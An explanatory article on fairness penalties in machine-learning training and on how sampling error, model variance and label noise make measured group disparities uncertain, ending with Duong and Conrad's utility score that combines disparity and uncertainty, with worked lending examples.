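# Fairness penalties that account for uncertainty in machine-learning training

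## What is a fairness penalty in machine learning?

A fairness penalty is an extra term in the quantity that a machine-learning model is trained to minimise. The term grows when the model treats groups of people differently, for instance when it approves loans for men more often than for women. Training then has to balance accurate prediction against equal treatment, and a weight chosen in advance determines how much the penalty counts. Many researchers call it a fairness regulariser.

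### A lender's classifier

Suppose a lender uses a program to decide loan applications. The program is a classifier. It takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and credit history, and returns a yes or a no. It usually computes a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay, and returns a yes if the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant with a score of 0.62 gets the loan and an applicant with 0.47 does not. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) treat the threshold as a business decision, based on factors such as the lender's target approval rate and appetite for risk, and hold it fixed during training.

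The score comes from a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. For this the lender needs past loans with known outcomes, and a training loss: one number for how badly the scores fit those outcomes. The usual choice for probability predictions is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which the course notes for Data 100 define as

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

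Here n is the number of loans, p is a borrower's score, and y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A borrower who repaid adds 0.11 to the sum if the score was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. A model that gives every borrower a score of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69.

Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times.

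A model generally fits the loans it was trained on better than other loans, so the lender splits its records into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to choose settings that gradient descent does not adjust, and the test set only for a final check.

### Measuring the disparity

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that sorts people into groups for a fairness check. Say it gives the lender two groups, A and B. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness*, use a single notation that covers many of the common fairness criteria. They write

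P(E1 | E2, Z = i)

for the probability of an event E1 among those members of group i for whom E2 holds, where Z is the protected attribute. To estimate it, count the people in group i for whom E2 holds (n), count how many of them also have E1 (k), and divide k by n. The disparity is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. It runs from 0, for equal rates, to 1.

The choice of E1 and E2 is the choice of a fairness criterion. For the lender:

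- Statistical parity takes approval as E1 and puts no condition in E2. It asks for equal approval rates among all applicants.
- Equal opportunity takes approval as E1 and repayment as E2. It asks for equal approval rates among the people who truly qualify, meaning those who would repay.
- Predictive parity swaps the two, with repayment as E1 and approval as E2. It asks that approved applicants repay at equal rates.

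Now suppose the lender runs its classifier over 150 past loans, where it knows who repaid, and counts what the classifier would have decided.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Applicants who repay | 72 | 30 |
| Approvals | 60 | 20 |
| Approvals of applicants who repay | 54 | 18 |

For statistical parity, the rates are 60/100 = 0.60 and 20/50 = 0.40, a disparity of 0.20. For equal opportunity, they are 54/72 = 0.75 and 18/30 = 0.60, a disparity of 0.15. Predictive parity holds exactly, since 54/60 and 18/20 are both 0.90. One set of decisions can therefore meet one criterion and fail two others, so somebody has to decide which criterion matters before training starts. Google's *Fairness* course module points out that statistical parity ignores differences in qualifications between the groups. Equal opportunity takes qualifications into account but is calculated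 from fewer people. Group B has only 30 applicants who repay, and a different decision about one of them would change its rate by more than three percentage points.

### Adding the disparity to the loss

With a penalty, training minimises a sum:

training objective = log loss + λ × penalty

λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. In the simplest design, a plain penalty, the added term is the estimated disparity. Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues, in *Enforcing Fairness via Constraint Injection with FaUCI*, apply this design to any model that learns by gradient descent and let the user choose any fairness measure that stays between 0 and 1.

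To see what λ does, suppose training could produce either of two models. Model 1 has a log loss of 0.40 and a disparity of 0.20. Model 2 predicts a little worse, with a log loss of 0.43, but has a disparity of 0.05.

| λ | Model 1 total | Model 2 total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.430 | Model 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.435 | Model 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 0.440 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.455 | Model 2 |

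The switch comes at 0.2 because Model 2 has 0.03 more log loss and 0.15 less disparity, and 0.03/0.15 is 0.2. The penalty weight sets how much additional log loss is acceptable for each unit of disparity removed, but it does not specify how much disparity the finished model will have.

Gradient descent trains a model in steps that follow the slope of the prediction loss plus the fairness penalty. Each step is a compromise between improving prediction and narrowing the gap between groups. This works only if the penalty has a usable slope.

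### Soft counts

A count of yes/no decisions has no usable slope. Suppose a training step raises one group B applicant's score from 0.47 to 0.48. The answer is still no, so group B's approval rate stays at 0.40 and the disparity is unchanged. If a later step raises the same score from 0.49 to 0.51, the approval rate jumps to 0.42. A graph of the disparity against any parameter is therefore flat except for sudden jumps, and it gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the parameter. A classifier's error rate has the same problem, and lecturers at the University of Washington give this as the reason for training on a smooth substitute such as the log loss.

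The repair for the penalty is similar. A soft count replaces the tally of yes/no decisions with a sum of numbers that change smoothly. One way is to add up the scores themselves. Another is to add up smoothed decisions, each given by

σ(κ(p − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

with p the score, τ the threshold and κ a sharpness setting. The result is near 1 for a clear approval, near 0 for a clear rejection, and exactly 0.5 at the threshold. Fang and colleagues use the mirror image of this formula, for rejections, with κ = 10.

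If five applicants have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2, and two are approved, the true approval rate is 0.40. The scores add up to 2.65, a rate of 0.53. Smoothed decisions with κ = 10 add up to 2.56, which is hardly closer to the true count, while κ = 100 gives 2.01. Sharper smoothing tracks the real decisions better, but it also flattens the slope for everyone who is not right at the threshold, making the curve almost a step function again. Training therefore optimises a surrogate that can differ from the actual disparity. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers compute the disparities they report sometimes from predicted probabilities and sometimes from yes/no decisions.

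### Early penalties and a recent one

Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely makes a model much fairer, because other facts about a person carry the same information. In their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) list postcode as a possible proxy for race, and occupation and working hours as proxies for gender.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, measured how little deletion helps and offered one of the first fairness penalties as a remedy. Their prejudice remover penalises the mutual information between the prediction y and the protected attribute s,

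Σ P(y, s) ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s)) ]

which is zero when knowing a person's group gives no clue to the model's answer. To compute it they averaged the predicted probabilities within each group, an early use of soft counts. They tested it on 16,281 records from the US census, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high income. Ordinary logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, was right 85.1% of the time and predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, with a gap of 0.189. Without the sex column the gap was still 0.184. With the penalty at weights of 5, 15 and 30 it fell to 0.143, 0.050 and 0.010, and accuracy fell to 84.2%, 80.1% and 76.9%. The last figure is less impressive than it looks. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data had high incomes, and men made up about two thirds of the records, so a model that answered "low" for everybody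 would have been right roughly 76% of the time.

That drift towards a useless model can also happen with other penalties. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) point out that a model with the same prediction for everyone minimises each of their penalties exactly, and that increasing λ pushes training towards such a model. Their penalties compare pairs of people, one from each group, and give more weight to a difference in predictions when the pair's actual outcomes were similar. In the group version, a pair that favours A can offset a pair that favours B, while in the individual version every difference adds to the penalty. All the penalties are convex, so the objective has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck, as it occasionally did with the prejudice remover.

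Berk and his co-authors also distinguished two uses of the protected attribute. The prejudice remover fits different parameters for each group, so the finished model needs an applicant's sex as an input. In what Berk and his co-authors call the single-model setting, all groups share one set of parameters, and the protected attribute is used only to calculate the penalty. A lender could train this way without ever asking new applicants for their sex, but it would still need that information during training, because it can't compare group rates without group labels. Google notes the same obstacle for equal opportunity.

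The form of the objective has changed little since. Fang and colleagues still minimise a prediction loss plus λ times a fairness term, but their term measures a new disparity, the difference between groups in the effort rejected applicants would need to win approval, such as raising their income or reducing their debt. On 9,195 US mortgages, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men even under a model that met statistical parity. Higher values of λ cut the difference in average effort by more than half while predictive performance stayed about the same, at least in the version that treats an applicant's features as separately adjustable.

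### Other ways to pursue the same aim

A fairness penalty acts during training. A lender could instead change the data beforehand, say by giving more weight to group B's successful loans, and then train an ordinary model. Or it could leave the model alone and adjust the decisions afterwards, say by lowering group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. Caton and Haas consider both approaches flexible, because altering the data works with any kind of model and adjusting the output works even if nobody can see inside the model. But both may raise legal questions, and neither controls what the training itself optimises. A penalty does, but it requires access to the training process. Group-specific thresholds also require the protected attribute at the moment of decision, which a penalty may not.

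A constraint is the closest alternative to a penalty. The lender sets a limit on disparity, say 0.10, and looks for the model with the lowest log loss that stays within it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that constraints are the better starting point whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. If the training problem is convex, some penalty weight gives the same answer as the constraint, though the lender will rarely know which weight. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so such a weight may not exist.

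For example, suppose the lender has a third candidate, Model 3, with a log loss of 0.425 and a disparity of 0.10. Under the limit of 0.10, the lender would choose Model 3, because Model 1 exceeds the limit and Model 2 has a higher log loss. But the lender would not choose it under any penalty weight, because Model 3 beats Model 1 only if λ is above 0.25 and beats Model 2 only if λ is below 0.1.

Ramirez and colleagues' second objection to a fixed penalty is that it makes accountability harder. Anyone can check a claim that the disparity is at most 0.10, and raising that limit is visible. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. One alternative they describe, the Lagrangian method, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training, so that λ rises while the disparity exceeds the limit and falls when the disparity is below it. They accept a fixed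 penalty when fairness is a preference to weigh against other goals, as it might be for a lender that wants to reduce disparity but has no legal limit to meet. They also acknowledge that a constraint doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model that meets the limit on training data may exceed it on new data.

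## Why is a measured disparity uncertain?

The lender's disparity of 0.20 comes from 150 past applicants. Another 150 applicants from the same population would almost certainly give a different figure, even with the same classifier, because chance determines which applicants are in the records. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate, though not always the largest.

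### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error (SE) gives the typical size of the sampling error. For the difference between two observed rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

and the usual 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 × SE. If the lender could draw new samples many times over, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

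For statistical parity, the lender has rates of 0.60 among 100 applicants and 0.40 among 50, a difference of 0.20. The standard error is 0.085 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.37, so the true gap could be almost zero or more than a third. For equal opportunity, which uses only 72 and 30 applicants, the difference is 0.15, the standard error is 0.103, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.35. A negative value would mean that the classifier favours group B. Because the interval includes zero, the lender cannot rule out equal treatment by this criterion.

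Quadrupling the number of people in both groups would halve the standard error. Adding people only to the larger group reduces it just a little. With 1,000 applicants in group A and still 50 in group B, the standard error for statistical parity would fall from 0.085 to 0.071.

Intervals from real audits can be just as wide. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for an early warning system, includes a group of 42 people whose gender was unknown. The system identified 66.7% of those in the group who were actually in the positive class, with an interval from 44% to 88%. The interval came from a bootstrap, in which a program draws people at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies.

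### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis describes the knowledge about each group's rate as a probability distribution. One common starting point, or prior, is the Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n cases it becomes Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with

mean = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

variance = (k + 1)(n − k + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)]

Suppose a classifier approves 80 of 100 people in one group and 8 of 10 in another.

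| | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Posterior mean | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| Posterior variance | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| 95% interval | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.48 to 0.94 |

The measured disparity is zero, but the variance for the small group is nine times that for the larger group, and the small group's true approval rate could easily be 0.55 or 0.90. The measured disparity is therefore weak evidence that the two groups are treated equally.

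The prior also has a drawback. It pulls both means towards one half, and the small group's further, so two identical observed rates produce means that differ by 0.044. The prior is useful when an observed rate is at or near 0 or 1. If the classifier approved all 10 people in the small group, the standard-error formula would give that group's rate an error of zero, which implies that ten cases are enough to know the rate exactly. The Beta distribution would still have a standard deviation of 0.077.

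### Why measured disparities are too large on average

Suppose a classifier treats two groups identically, with a true approval rate of one half in each, and we sample 50 people from each group. Chance puts the first group ahead in some samples and the second in others, so the signed differences average out to zero. But a disparity is an absolute difference, so a lead for either group counts as unfairness and the leads don't cancel. The standard error of the difference is 0.10, and the absolute value of a normally distributed error averages about 0.8 times its standard error, so the expected disparity is about 0.08.

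With ten such groups, the expected gap between the largest and smallest observed rates is about 0.22. The expected gap shrinks slowly as groups get larger, and is still 0.025 for two groups of 500. The distortion mostly affects small disparities. If the true gap between two groups of 50 were 0.20, the measured gap would average only slightly more.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways to summarise differences between groups. They proved the upward bias for three and found it in simulations for all six. The proof for absolute differences uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For two observed rates,

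E|p₁ − p₂| ≥ |E(p₁ − p₂)|

where E is the average over many samples. The right-hand side is the true disparity.

The bias in the variance of the rates across groups can be calculated exactly. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. The correction subtracts that mean and replaces any negative result with zero. With two groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error of the difference from the squared disparity. The correction lowers the lender's disparity from 0.20 to about 0.18 for statistical parity and from 0.15 to about 0.11 for equal opportunity.

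Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because the original sample already contains sampling noise, and resampling it adds nearly the same amount again. Lum and her co-authors' "double-corrected" estimate subtracts both amounts. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance between groups.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
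|---|---|---|---|
| Truly equal | 0% | 0% | 99% or more |
| Truly unequal | 10–15% | 60–68% | 93–95% |

When the groups were equal, the uncorrected interval missed the truth every time.

They then trained a classifier on Adult, a widely used set of US census records on income. Uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity between racial groups and between age groups in true positive rates, which equal opportunity requires to be equal. The double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest racial group made up only 0.9% of the test data, so a real disparity against it would be hard to detect, and the result doesn't prove equal treatment. But a developer who relied on the uncorrected intervals might have given up accuracy to reduce a gap that was partly noise. A plain penalty carries the same risk, which is greater when each training step uses only a small batch of records.

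### Small groups at the intersections

A model can treat women and Black people acceptably on average while treating Black women badly. Checking for this means dividing the data by combinations of protected groups. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, measured how quickly the groups in the Adult dataset shrink as the data is divided this way.

| Attributes combined | Median group | Smallest group |
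|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender, nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality, race | 172 | 5 |

The researchers had already merged some racial categories and reduced nationality to two categories. One remedy they tested was to let larger groups inform the estimates for smaller ones, so that data on women in general help to estimate the rate for Black women. With a tenth of the training data, raw group rates predicted test-set outcomes with a log loss of 0.458, and a model that shared information this way lowered the log loss to 0.438. The gain depends on related groups resembling each other, which may not hold for the group an auditor is worried about.

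Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep the groups separate and test whether chance alone could explain each gap. Their procedure, SAFT, compares the rate of favourable decisions in one group with the rate among everybody else. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, SAFT uses a Wald test, which reports a violation when the standard-error interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test with a flat prior over the four outcomes, which implies a Beta(1,1) prior for each rate. This test draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution, calculates the difference for each pair, and reports a violation if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

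The two methods differ most for tiny groups, as these intervals from the Adult dataset show. A negative value means that the classifier predicted high incomes less often for the group than for everyone else.

| Group | People | Standard-error interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
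| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the group of two, the standard-error formula gives an interval that is far too narrow. Neither person received a favourable prediction, so the estimated error for their rate is zero. Bootstrapping gives the same interval because resampling two identical outcomes can only reproduce them.

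Ferrara and his co-authors also trained classifiers on 20 random splits of Adult and of COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They compared SAFT with the common rule that any gap above 0.1 is a violation. The fixed rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily have been noise, and it missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule flagged a violation in roughly half of the splits, while SAFT's result was the same in all 20.

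If a group is small enough, even extreme treatment goes undetected. When a classifier rejects half of the population, SAFT finds a violation in a group of 10 only if at least 9 are rejected. When it rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before even rejecting all of them counts as a violation. "No violation found" can therefore mean only that the group is small. An auditor who checks many groups has the opposite problem. Forty separate tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if every group received equal treatment. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites work by Cherian and Candès that addresses this by testing all the groups jointly. It also notes that most such methods measure the uncertainty but don't provide a rule for whether to act on it, collect more data or leave the model alone.

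### Uncertainty that sampling error leaves out

All these calculations treat the model as fixed and the group labels as correct. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, attribute the total uncertainty to four sources: irreducible randomness in outcomes, parameter estimation, the choice of model, and the sample of data. Errors in the group labels are a fifth source. A larger test set affects these sources differently.

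| Source | Example for the lender | Does testing more people help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few people in a group | Only 30 members of group B repaid | Yes |
| Choosing and fitting the model | Retraining gives a different classifier | No |
| Randomness in outcomes | Of two identical borrowers, one loses a job | For group rates, yes; for one borrower, no |
| Noisy or missing labels | The lender guesses race from postcode | Not by itself |

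**Choosing and fitting the model.** A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the program reads the records. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same speech recognition model with six different seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points from seed to seed, while the bootstrap interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, compared with 8.3% for how strongly the model compressed the audio. In a separate test on accents, almost four times as much test data made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but barely changed the variation between seeds.

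This effect varies by setting. Compression mattered more than the seed for age and gender gaps, and with about twice as much training data, the seed was no longer the largest influence on most measures. Even so, a sampling interval around one trained model can badly understate how much the disparity would change if a lender retrained the model.

Panero and her co-authors trained models under a limit on the share of the variation in predictions that could come from protected attributes. In simulations, the fitted parameters met the limit exactly, but once the analysis allowed for uncertainty about those parameters, the probability that the true share exceeded the limit was above one half. The reason is again Jensen's inequality, because errors in the parameters raise this share on average. On COMPAS, with 5,855 defendants, the intervals for models trained with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped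 too much to distinguish the models. On the records of 20,800 law students, even models with neighbouring limits were distinguishable. A developer who needs to stay below a limit should therefore aim below it, by a margin that depends on the data.

**Randomness in outcomes.** Repayment depends partly on events that no application form could predict, so chance affects who is counted when measuring equal opportunity. A natural measure of this randomness for one borrower is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the true probability of repayment. It is largest at p = 0.5. More records can improve the estimate of p but cannot remove the randomness.

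Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) built a benchmark of ten datasets, *FairlyUncertain*, to test such estimates for individuals. They argue that a good estimate should match the variation in real outcomes and change little with arbitrary training settings. They compared the formula above, applied to a model's predicted probabilities, with three methods that train many models and measure how much they disagree. On Adult, the formula did better, with a log loss of 0.31 against 0.82 to 0.90 for the others. This comparison favours the formula, because its model trains on log loss and the disagreement scores are not all meant as standard deviations. The stability results are more informative. When they varied the depth of the decision trees, the estimate for the most affected person in Adult had a standard deviation of 0.13 with the formula and 0.45 with one of the disagreement methods. The simplest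 disagreement method was even more stable, at 0.08, but matched real outcomes poorly.

They also let models decline to decide the most uncertain cases. On a US income prediction task, the best method answered 83% of cases and reduced the error rate from 0.22 to 0.18, but it did not make the model's treatment of the groups more equal. The disparity in favourable predictions was 0.19, compared with 0.18 before.

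**Noisy or missing labels.** Suppose the true approval rates are 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B, but a fifth of the people labelled A belong to B, and a fifth of those labelled B belong to A. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured rates will be 0.56 and 0.44, and the disparity will shrink from 0.20 to 0.12. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 0.12. Real errors are rarely this regular. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that when auditors infer race from other information, their regression estimates become weighted mixtures of several groups' effects, with weights that depend on which groups are mistaken for which.

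An auditor can also recommend a different remedy when demographic labels are missing or when the audit is simply repeated. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) found that hiding labels from the methods under comparison changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new seed changed it more often, in 53.8% of cases, partly because each rerun also drew different records. Tomar used the true labels to measure the disparities, so the experiment omits the additional error that an auditor without those labels would face.

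### Unequal uncertainty between groups

Duong and Conrad's uncertainty score measures uncertainty about a disparity, meaning how precisely the data determine two groups' rates. Separately, a model may make less certain predictions for one group than for another. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) treats this difference as a form of unfairness in its own right, and it can persist no matter how many people an auditor tests.

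Neural networks that represent each parameter as a probability distribution can give different predictions for the same person. The spread of those predictions measures uncertainty about the parameters, and the randomness remaining within each prediction measures noise in the data. A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but not equally certain, or the reverse. In one artificial dataset, such a network was right 95% of the time for both groups, but its estimate of data noise was 4.68 times as high for one of them. In another, both kinds of uncertainty were nearly equal across the groups, but accuracy was 74% for one and 93% for the other.

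The larger group does not always get the more certain predictions. COMPAS contains 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, so if sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, the rates for Black defendants would be more certain. Yet model uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants, and estimated data noise was 1.46 times as high. Kuzucu and his co-authors report these ratios without confidence intervals, so the sampling error in the ratios is unknown.

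## How can disparity and uncertainty be combined in one utility score?

Anyone choosing between classifiers has to weigh how large each disparity is against how precisely the data determine it. Duong and Conrad combine the two in a single number to rank any set of candidates. Their method applies to what they call decision-makers, which include people and companies as well as machine-learning models.

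### Which cases are better than others?

In their example, two companies are hiring, and all the applicants are equally qualified. Company A has three yellow and three blue applicants, hires the yellow ones and rejects the blue ones. Company B does the same with one applicant of each colour. The disparity is 1 at both companies.

The evidence against company A is stronger. If B had picked one of its two applicants at random, it would have picked the yellow applicant half the time. If A had picked three of its six at random, it would have picked all three yellow applicants only one time in 20. Duong and Conrad therefore prefer company B. But if both companies had hired everybody, Duong and Conrad would prefer company A, because more decisions would support the conclusion that it treats the groups equally. Duong (2024) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Machine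 Learning*, that "our preferences invert" when neither decision-maker discriminates.

Taken to the extremes, this gives an order for four cases, from best to worst:

| Case | Disparity | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainly fair | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainly unfair | 1 | 1 |
| Certainly unfair | 1 | 0 |

Looking for low disparity and low uncertainty together would conflict with the order. When analysts want to minimise two measures, they often begin by discarding every option that another option beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. The remaining options form the Pareto front. This procedure would discard company B, because company A has the same disparity and less uncertainty, yet Duong and Conrad prefer B.

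A weighted sum of disparity and uncertainty can't rank certain fairness above uncertain fairness and also rank uncertain unfairness above certain unfairness. Uncertainty has to be penalized in the first case and rewarded in the second. No fixed weight does both, so the effect of uncertainty has to depend on the size of the disparity.

### The uncertainty score

The uncertainty score starts from the posterior variance of each group's rate, calculated from a Beta(1,1) prior. Duong and Conrad divide each variance by 1/18 and take the mean of the two results:

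s = ½ × (V₁/(1/18) + V₂/(1/18)) = 9 × (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the two posterior variances, and 1/18 is the variance of Beta(1,2), the posterior for a group whose only member was rejected. No group with at least one member can have a larger variance, so s runs from just above 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when each group has a single member. A group with no members would have the prior's variance of 1/12, which is 1.5 when divided by 1/18. The method does not cover such a group, whose observed rate is undefined.

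The score also has a simple statistical meaning. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so s is nine times the posterior variance of the difference between the groups' rates. The standard deviation of that difference is therefore √s/3. If a classifier approves half of the people in each of two equally large groups, the values are:

| People in each group | Uncertainty score | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
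|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.346 | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.085 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.044 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | −0.04 to 0.04 |

With 100 people in each group, the true rates could still differ by more than a tenth, but the score is already within 0.05 of the value that represents complete certainty.

More data usually lowers the score, but it can raise it. If a classifier has approved all three members of a group and then rejects a fourth, the group's scaled variance rises from 0.48 to 0.57, because the rejection makes middling approval rates more plausible. This contradicts Duong and Conrad's statement that the variance falls whenever either parameter of the Beta distribution grows, but their choice of 1/18 as the maximum is still correct.

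They calculate the disparity from the observed rates, not the posterior means. They recommend the posterior means only to users who believe from the start that both groups have a 50% chance of the favourable outcome. In the earlier example of 80 approvals out of 100 and 8 out of 10, the disparity is therefore 0, whereas the posterior means would give 0.044.

Their paper calls the uncertainty aleatoric, a term that normally refers to randomness in the outcomes themselves. In the definitions that Rosenblatt and Witter use, aleatoric uncertainty remains however large the sample is, while epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. By these definitions, the score measures epistemic uncertainty. It leaves out a model's confidence in its individual predictions, which *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) builds into a fairness measure for large language models.

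### The utility score

Picture a square with disparity δ along the bottom edge and the uncertainty score s up the side. Every decision-maker is a point in it. The best point, certain fairness, is the bottom left corner (0, 0), and the worst, certain unfairness, is the bottom right corner (1, 0). Duong and Conrad define utility as the distance from the worst point minus the distance from the best:

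u = √((1 − δ)² + s²) − √(δ² + s²)

The formula adapts TOPSIS, a 1981 method for ranking options by their distances from an ideal option and a worst option. TOPSIS normally defines the worst option by the worst value of each measure, which here would be maximum disparity and maximum uncertainty. Duong and Conrad had to change this because they rank unfairness as worse when it is certain.

The four corners of the square have utilities of 1 for certain fairness, 0.414 for uncertain fairness, −0.414 for uncertain unfairness and −1 for certain unfairness, which is the required order. Duong and Conrad also offer (u + 1)/2 as a score between 0 and 1.

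The two companies make a short worked example. Company A hired 3 of 3 yellow candidates, so the posterior for that group is Beta(4,1), with a variance of 4/(5² × 6) = 0.0267. Multiplied by 18, this is 0.480. The blue group, with 0 of 3, has Beta(1,4) and the same variance. So δ = 1.000, s = 0.480, and

u = √(0² + 0.480²) − √(1² + 0.480²) = 0.480 − 1.109 = −0.629

At company B each group has one member and a variance of exactly 1/18. So δ = 1.000, s = 1.000, and

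u = √(0² + 1²) − √(1² + 1²) = 1 − 1.414 = −0.414

Company B has the higher utility, as intended. If both companies had hired everybody, A would have scored higher, with 0.629 to B's 0.414.

The effect of uncertainty reverses at a disparity of 0.5 because added uncertainty moves a point straight up, and its distance from the nearer reference point grows faster than its distance from the other. Utility therefore falls when disparity is below 0.5, where the nearer point is the best one, and rises when disparity is above 0.5, where the nearer point is the worst one. At exactly 0.5, the two distances are equal and utility is 0, whatever the uncertainty.

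### How much does uncertainty count?

If the disparity is known with certainty, the formula reduces to u = 1 − 2δ. Any utility u can therefore be expressed as an equivalent disparity, (1 − u)/2, which would have the same utility if there were no uncertainty.

For statistical parity, the lender has a disparity of 0.20, an uncertainty score of 0.062 and a utility of 0.593. The equivalent disparity is 0.203, so the uncertainty has about the same effect as 0.003 more disparity, even though the 95% interval for the lender's gap ran from 0.03 to 0.37. This adjustment is in the opposite direction from Lum and her co-authors' correction, which reduced the same disparity to about 0.18.

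Uncertainty matters much more in tiny groups. If a classifier approves 3 of 6 people in each of two groups, the disparity is 0 but the uncertainty score is 0.5. The utility is 0.618, the same as for a disparity of 0.19 with no uncertainty.

Such trade-offs follow what economists call indifference curves, along which utility stays the same. Duong and Conrad solved for these curves with symbolic algebra software, but left the general solutions out of the paper as too long to be insightful. There is a compact form, because the points whose distances from two fixed points differ by a constant amount form a hyperbola:

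δ = ½ − (u/2) × √(1 + 4s²/(1 − u²))

With u = 0.6, for example, a disparity of 0.20 known with certainty ranks equally with a disparity of 0.10 at an uncertainty score of 0.35, roughly the score for two groups of 10. At an uncertainty score of 0.5, the disparity would have to be 0.02 to rank equally. If each group has one member, the highest possible utility is 0.414, so even a disparity of zero would rank lower.

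### Rankings of invented and real decision-makers

For a finite set of candidates, selection is simple. Calculate every utility and take the highest. Duong and Conrad did this first with invented data. They gave each of two groups 1, 5, 10 or 50 members and considered every possible number of favourable decisions, which makes 70 possibilities for each group and 4,900 pairs. These are some of the results at the top and bottom of their ranking:

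| Favourable decisions in the two groups | Disparity | Uncertainty score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 and 50 of 50 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 0 of 50 and 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 49 of 50 and 49 of 50 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.988 |
| 0 of 50 and 49 of 50 | 0.98 | 0.009 | −0.958 |
| 50 of 50 and 0 of 50 | 1 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The formula ranks the extreme cases as its inventors intended. As a side effect, a decision-maker who rejects everybody ties for first place, while one who approves 25 of 50 people in each group has a utility of only 0.919, even though both treat the groups equally. This is because a rate near 0 or 1 has a smaller posterior variance than a rate near one half, even when the groups are the same size.

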